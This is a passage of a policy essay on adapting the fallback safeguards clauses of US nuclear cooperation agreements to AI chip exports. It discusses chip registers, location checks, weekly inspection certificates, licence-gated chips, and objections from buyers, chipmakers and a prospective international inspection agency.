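| Random request to send in a chip | Whether that chip is nearby | High | Embassies need storage and trained staff |
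| Location check by reply time | Roughly where a running chip is | High | It cannot find a chip in transit or in a warehouse |
| Audit of computing sold | How much computing each customer gets | Medium | The provider has to open its records |

Only the last check in the table shows who is using the chips, so an agency that did the other four perfectly could still miss remote use. Location matters much more for nuclear material, because nobody can use a fuel rod remotely. A chip clause should borrow the wording that GAO found in some US agreements, which suspends US rights "to the extent" that the other inspector's safeguards apply. If an agency checked only location, the United States could then still examine customer records.

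The United States would also keep the powers that do not depend on visits, such as licensing new exports, restricting remote access and listing companies that break the rules. The transfer agreements with Israel and Iran likewise left all other American rights unchanged.

### A register in place of the inventory

Under the transfer agreements, the inventory showed both governments which goods the IAEA was responsible for. Chips would need a similar inventory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which owners record each chip and its location with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep one, partly so that officials can compare reports and spot patterns of diversion. They admit that covering re-exports from third countries would require more cooperation than some governments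 may give.

Chips are easier to list than plutonium, because inspectors have to calculate how much plutonium a reactor produces. Each chip has a serial number, and advanced chips also hold a unique cryptographic key that can prove their identity. The key is better for a register because a sticker is easy to fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme involved non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers, meant to pass for the missing servers during an inspection. Inspectors can detect such replicas by switching on a sample of the chips and verifying their keys.

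For new shipments, the nuclear timetable allowed up to 44 days before the IAEA took over, and American rights stayed active in the meantime. For chips, the exporter could enter them in a register before they left the factory, and American rights would lapse when the agency verifying the chips confirmed that they were running at the right address. If the agency did nothing, American rights would continue. The 1963 agreement with Japan had the opposite default, since goods went on the inventory unless the IAEA objected within thirty days.

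Removal from the register needs more care than it got in the nuclear agreements, because chips break and go out of date. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would replace about 160 a year. An owner could hide smuggling among these failures by reporting working chips as broken. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests verifying that chips are decommissioned, much as with the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials, so that chips reported as broken are not resold.

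Removing an item from the nuclear inventory while it was still in the country revived the American rights over it, whatever the reason for the removal. A chip register should record why each chip was removed. The American rights should revive at once if the agency could no longer find the chip, but nobody would need them if the agency had watched it being destroyed.

A limit on chip performance would need regular revision, because a top chip becomes an ordinary one within a few years, even if it still works. The nuclear rules could keep the same limits in kilograms for decades, because a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous in 2026 as it was in 1965. The Iran agreement offers a model for revision. Whenever the IAEA's Board changed its safeguards rules, the parties had to amend the agreement if the two governments requested it.

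A register does not cover chips that nobody has registered, and the nuclear record on this kind of gap is discouraging. Israel accepted inspection at Nahal Soreq while it ran an uninspected reactor in the Negev. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. A country could likewise register its American chips and train a dangerous model on unregistered Chinese ones.

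### What 35,000 chips could do in 44 days

The nuclear deadlines look slow when applied to computing. Under the November 2025 approvals, G42 and Humain could each buy up to 35,000 GB300s. Nvidia rates each chip at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a site with 35,000 of them would have a combined peak of 8.75 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Chips in a large training run usually spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they average a third of their peak, the site would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day.

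The table compares this with three known models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest version of Llama 3.1 (2024).

| Period | Nuclear equivalent | Operations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | The AEC's usual notice of a visit | 5 × 10²⁵ | More than Llama 3.1 |
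| 44 days | The longest expected gap before the IAEA listed new goods | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | About five GPT-4s |
| 184 days | Six months' notice to end an agreement | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Slightly less than Grok 4 |

The site could match GPT-4 in a little over eight days. These numbers are rough, but the order of magnitude is probably right. Every total would rise by half if the chips averaged half their peak. If the owner had spread the chips over several poorly connected sites, no single training run could use them all. The best models of 2026 probably took more computing than any of the three. Even so, a deadline measured in weeks would give a site time to train a substantial model.

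A site's size matters as much as the time. On the same assumptions, a site at the November 2026 rule's limit for renting to Chinese companies, about 760 H100s, would need more than two and a half years to match GPT-4's training compute. A clause could reasonably allow months for a site of that size and days for a site with 35,000 chips.

Delay also does more lasting harm with chips. If Israel had diverted 3 kilograms of uranium in March 1967, the uranium would still have existed in May, and inspectors could have looked for it. A training run produces a file that its owner can copy to another country within hours, and the chips look the same as before.

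Nuclear inspectors could also use a material balance, in which they added the opening stock to what arrived, subtracted what left, and compared the result with what was there. Inspectors can do this for chips but not for the computing done on them, because computing leaves no material to measure. If nobody recorded what the chips were doing, inspectors cannot work it out later.

### Who would end the suspension, and when

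In the nuclear agreements, the Board could end the suspension by deciding that the IAEA was unable to apply safeguards, but it had no deadline for deciding this. For a large chip site, the clause could instead require the agency to certify every seven days that nearly all the chips had reported from the right place, that inspectors had received the access they asked for, and that the site's customer records were complete. If the agency did not issue a certificate, for any reason, the American rights over that site would revive.

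The agency would not have to accuse anyone or hold a vote, the two steps most likely to make a board hesitate. A government that locked out the inspectors would get the same result as one whose network had failed, except that the operator of a failed network could restore its certificate within a day or two. Even in seven days, a site of 35,000 chips could do nearly as much computing as training GPT-4 took.

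The agency could not visit most sites every week, but software could collect the location reports daily, with random visits as a check. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar arrangement, in which a system continuously checks chips' locations by timing their replies, video is used periodically to confirm the results, and inspectors travel to high-risk sites or when something looks wrong. They estimate that the location checks would cost under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers that time the replies. The agency would have to guard those servers closely, because anyone who took control of them could fake a chip's location.

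As in the Iran agreement, the agency would have to be able to rule out misuse, not just inspect. If it had to certify this every week, it could not keep a site on the register through inspections alone.

The agency could still certify a site when Washington thought the agency's checks were poor. If a US complaint alone could revive the US rights, the United States could override the agency at will. The Israel and Iran agreements allowed that only if the United States ended the whole agreement. A small technical panel, appointed in advance, could instead rule on a complaint within ten days. The example site could do more computation in ten days than was used to train GPT-4, and Washington would have to accept that risk to have an independent inspector.

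*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes much further. It would keep inspectors in large data centres continuously. If the treaty's technical body judged that its methods could not give enough assurance about what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. The operator would thus bear the burden of any doubt, whereas the nuclear agreements merely changed who did the inspecting. That may suit a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, but it seems too harsh for ordinary trade, where a fault in the inspectors' equipment could shut down a commercial data centre.

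The revived rights should also last long enough to be useful. Under the nuclear agreements, the Board could put an item back on the inventory at any time. A chip clause could keep the American rights active until the United States had completed one full inspection, with a limit of perhaps thirty days so that it could not prolong them by delaying the inspection.

### What the inspector would hand over

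Even the Iran agreement, the more generous of the two, let the IAEA decide whether to share its records with returning American inspectors. The chip agency should have to share its records. It could keep a sealed copy of them for each site, which would go to the US government automatically when the certificate lapsed. The copy would have to include location logs, inspection reports, and records of failed chips and of how much computing each customer bought. Since nobody can reconstruct past computing from the chips, a gap in these records would be permanent.

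This information is more sensitive than a reactor's operating history, because a data centre's customers include companies and ministries with secrets. The records could identify customers by code, and American officials could ask for the names of those whose use looked suspicious. Better hardware might eventually reduce how much anyone has to hand over. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which could confirm a claim about how the chip is being used without revealing anything else about its use. For example, an owner might prove that no training run had exceeded a certain size. According to the paper, several technical problems would have to be solved first.

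Washington would probably also have its own information, which it lacked in the 1970s. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), and Nvidia also checks chips at customers' sites after delivery. Installing the software was optional when Nvidia first described it, but neoclouds outside the United States are now losing that choice. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a provider that refuses. A clause should not rely on the software as its only independent source, because Nvidia, as the seller, has a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong.

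### What Washington could do once its rights revived

**Inspection.** Inspecting chips would be easier than inspecting nuclear material was, because owners can send chips to the inspector. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for random return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers from the register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip already in China would probably not arrive in time.

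The sample could be small. If a tenth of the 35,000 chips were missing and BIS asked for 50 at random, the chance that none of the 50 was missing would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If only 2 per cent (700 chips) were missing, a sample of 50 would have about a 64 per cent chance of including a missing one, and BIS would need to ask for about 150 chips to raise that chance to 95 per cent. The test would not detect an owner who had rented the site to a forbidden customer, because every chip BIS asked for would still arrive on time.

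The United States could stop selling chips to the site at once, without the agency's permission. The site would fall behind its competitors within a few years, but it could do a great deal of computing in the meantime.

**Return.** Chips would be physically easier to return than spent fuel, which is radioactive and has to go somewhere that will accept it. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so the whole site would have just under 500 racks. As with nuclear material, a government that had shut out inspectors could also refuse to send anything back. The chips would also lose value every year, and any model trained on them would stay behind. Return would mainly suit a friendly country whose inspector had failed for lack of money, and even then fallback inspection would usually be enough.

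The nuclear agreements had no equivalent to disabling a chip remotely, since nobody could switch off a reactor in Israel from Washington. The monitoring software for today's exported chips can't disable them either. TechSpot reports that Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence without that ability to head off fears of a kill switch. The Chip Security Act would let officials know where chips are but not turn off diverted ones, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Representative Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with each chip checking its own licence.

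#### Chips that need a licence to keep running

Researchers call one version of Foster's idea offline licensing. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), it would work like this:

1. A licensing authority issues a cryptographic key for one chip, which unlocks a set amount of computing.
2. The chip counts its operations as it works.
3. When it has used up the amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.
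4. The operator gets a new key from the authority to resume full use.

The same paper suggests the scheme for exports to countries where thieves or smugglers might divert the chips. A licensed chip stops if no message comes, so a smuggler can't keep it running by unplugging the network cable. Unplugging the cable would defeat a kill switch, which works only if its signal reaches the chip.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) gives an example licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 runs at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about a week of continuous work, which would suit a weekly certificate. The designers thought a firmware version could reach new chips, and some already sold, within about a year in the best case, while a sturdier hardware version would take two to four years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute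 Governance* (2025) calls such licensing a controllable pause button, but warns that well-funded attackers might be able to tamper with the firmware; a government that had decided to break its promises would be such an attacker.

Who issues the licences matters more than the cryptography. If only the United States could renew them, it could threaten to shut down any data centre. Relying on the agency alone would mean that its bankruptcy shut them all down. To avoid both problems, the chips could accept a licence from either. The agency would renew the licences while it certified the site, so the United States could not stop the chips by withholding its own. Once the certificate lapsed, the agency would stop renewing them, and the site would need US licences to keep running.

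Suppose a site of 35,000 licensed chips shut out the agency on 1 March, and its last certificate and weekly licences ran out on 6 March. The United States could ask for 150 chips by 8 March and issue a two-day licence while it waited. If the chips did not arrive, the site would stop after about a week of unsupervised work, enough to train a model slightly smaller than GPT-4. On the nuclear timetable, the board would meet after two weeks and then allow two months for a remedy, so the site would run for 75 days and perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. If the chips did not need licences to run, the United States would learn of the problem just as early but could only stop further sales.

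### Objections from buyers

A buyer's government would object most strongly to letting others disable its chips. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries run on American chips would not want a foreign official to be able to shut them down during an unrelated dispute. Requiring both the agency and Washington to withhold a licence would partly address this objection, since the United States could not act alone while the agency was satisfied. The chips could also be designed to slow down instead of stopping when a licence is withheld, so that essential services kept running.

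Buyers could still suspect that the chips contain another, undisclosed switch. Open designs would help, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes open-source hardware for this kind of device. But a buyer would still have to trust that the factory had built the published design, and a government that sells "sovereign AI" might reasonably prefer slower chips from elsewhere. A first clause would probably have to leave out disabling, at least for chips already delivered, and rely on inspection and a halt to sales.

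Buyers could also ask why only they should face inspection. The United States could put a few American data centres on the register, much as it opened some of its own reactors to the IAEA in the 1960s. American companies would lose some privacy, but the agency would get practice at large sites before it had to inspect those in other countries.

A more basic objection is that chips are not uranium, since most of them do ordinary commercial work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) openly states that the hardware proposal rests on the premise that some AI may prove as powerful and dangerous as nuclear technology. A government that doubts this will see the clause as disguised trade policy. Limiting the clause to sites with thousands of advanced chips would address that doubt better than argument, because inspectors would never visit a university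 with fifty chips.

### Objections from chipmakers

Chipmakers can argue that buyers will switch to competitors who sell chips without conditions. Nuclear suppliers had the same worry, and common IAEA rules addressed it, but a common rule for chips would be harder to maintain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a shared list of countries that would need a licence from an international authority, and finds that such an agreement would be hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it. Nvidia's lead gives the United States time, but it would be risky to design a clause that depends on the lead lasting.

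The industry also worries about delay and security. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American reseller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that properly vetted customers in Malaysia already faced an entirely new layer of compliance under the November rule. He also said his company would adopt Nvidia's monitoring software if that helped its customers get approval. A clause could offer the same exchange. A site with an unbroken run of weekly certificates would get its next shipment without a long licence review, so inspections would save the site time as well as take it up.

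The security objection is strongest against licensing, because anyone who stole the signing key could shut down or unlock every chip that depended on it. Splitting the key among several officials would reduce the risk, and allowing only a fixed amount of computing per licence limits the damage from a forged one. Location checks do not have this risk, which is another reason to introduce them earlier.

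### Objections from the agency itself

An agency might take the clause as an insult, and the State Department made a similar point in 1976 when it refused to publish a list of triggers. The fallback rights in nuclear agreements did little visible harm to the IAEA, however. The automatic trigger is a more serious problem, because an inspector who knows that a missing certificate will bring back American inspectors may sign a doubtful one to avoid a crisis. The agency could reduce this temptation by publishing the figures behind each certificate, such as the share of chips that responded, so that the certificate would not depend on the inspector's signature alone.

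There may also be no agency that all parties would trust with deep visibility into their AI programmes, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns. The IAEA had an easier task, since counting fuel elements at a research reactor reveals little that a government wants to hide. Checking how chips are used could reveal a country's most valuable commercial and military work. An agency could begin with location and customer records, which reveal less, while the American rights over other uses stayed in force until governments trusted the agency with more.

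Even a trusted inspector cannot determine what governments do with its findings. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage supports creating such an agency and thinks the comparison between nuclear material and computing is better than many people believe. He wrote in June 2025, when Iran was being bombed even though nobody seriously doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country. A fallback clause gives a worried supplier an option before force is used, but it would not have much effect on a supplier that had already decided to use force.
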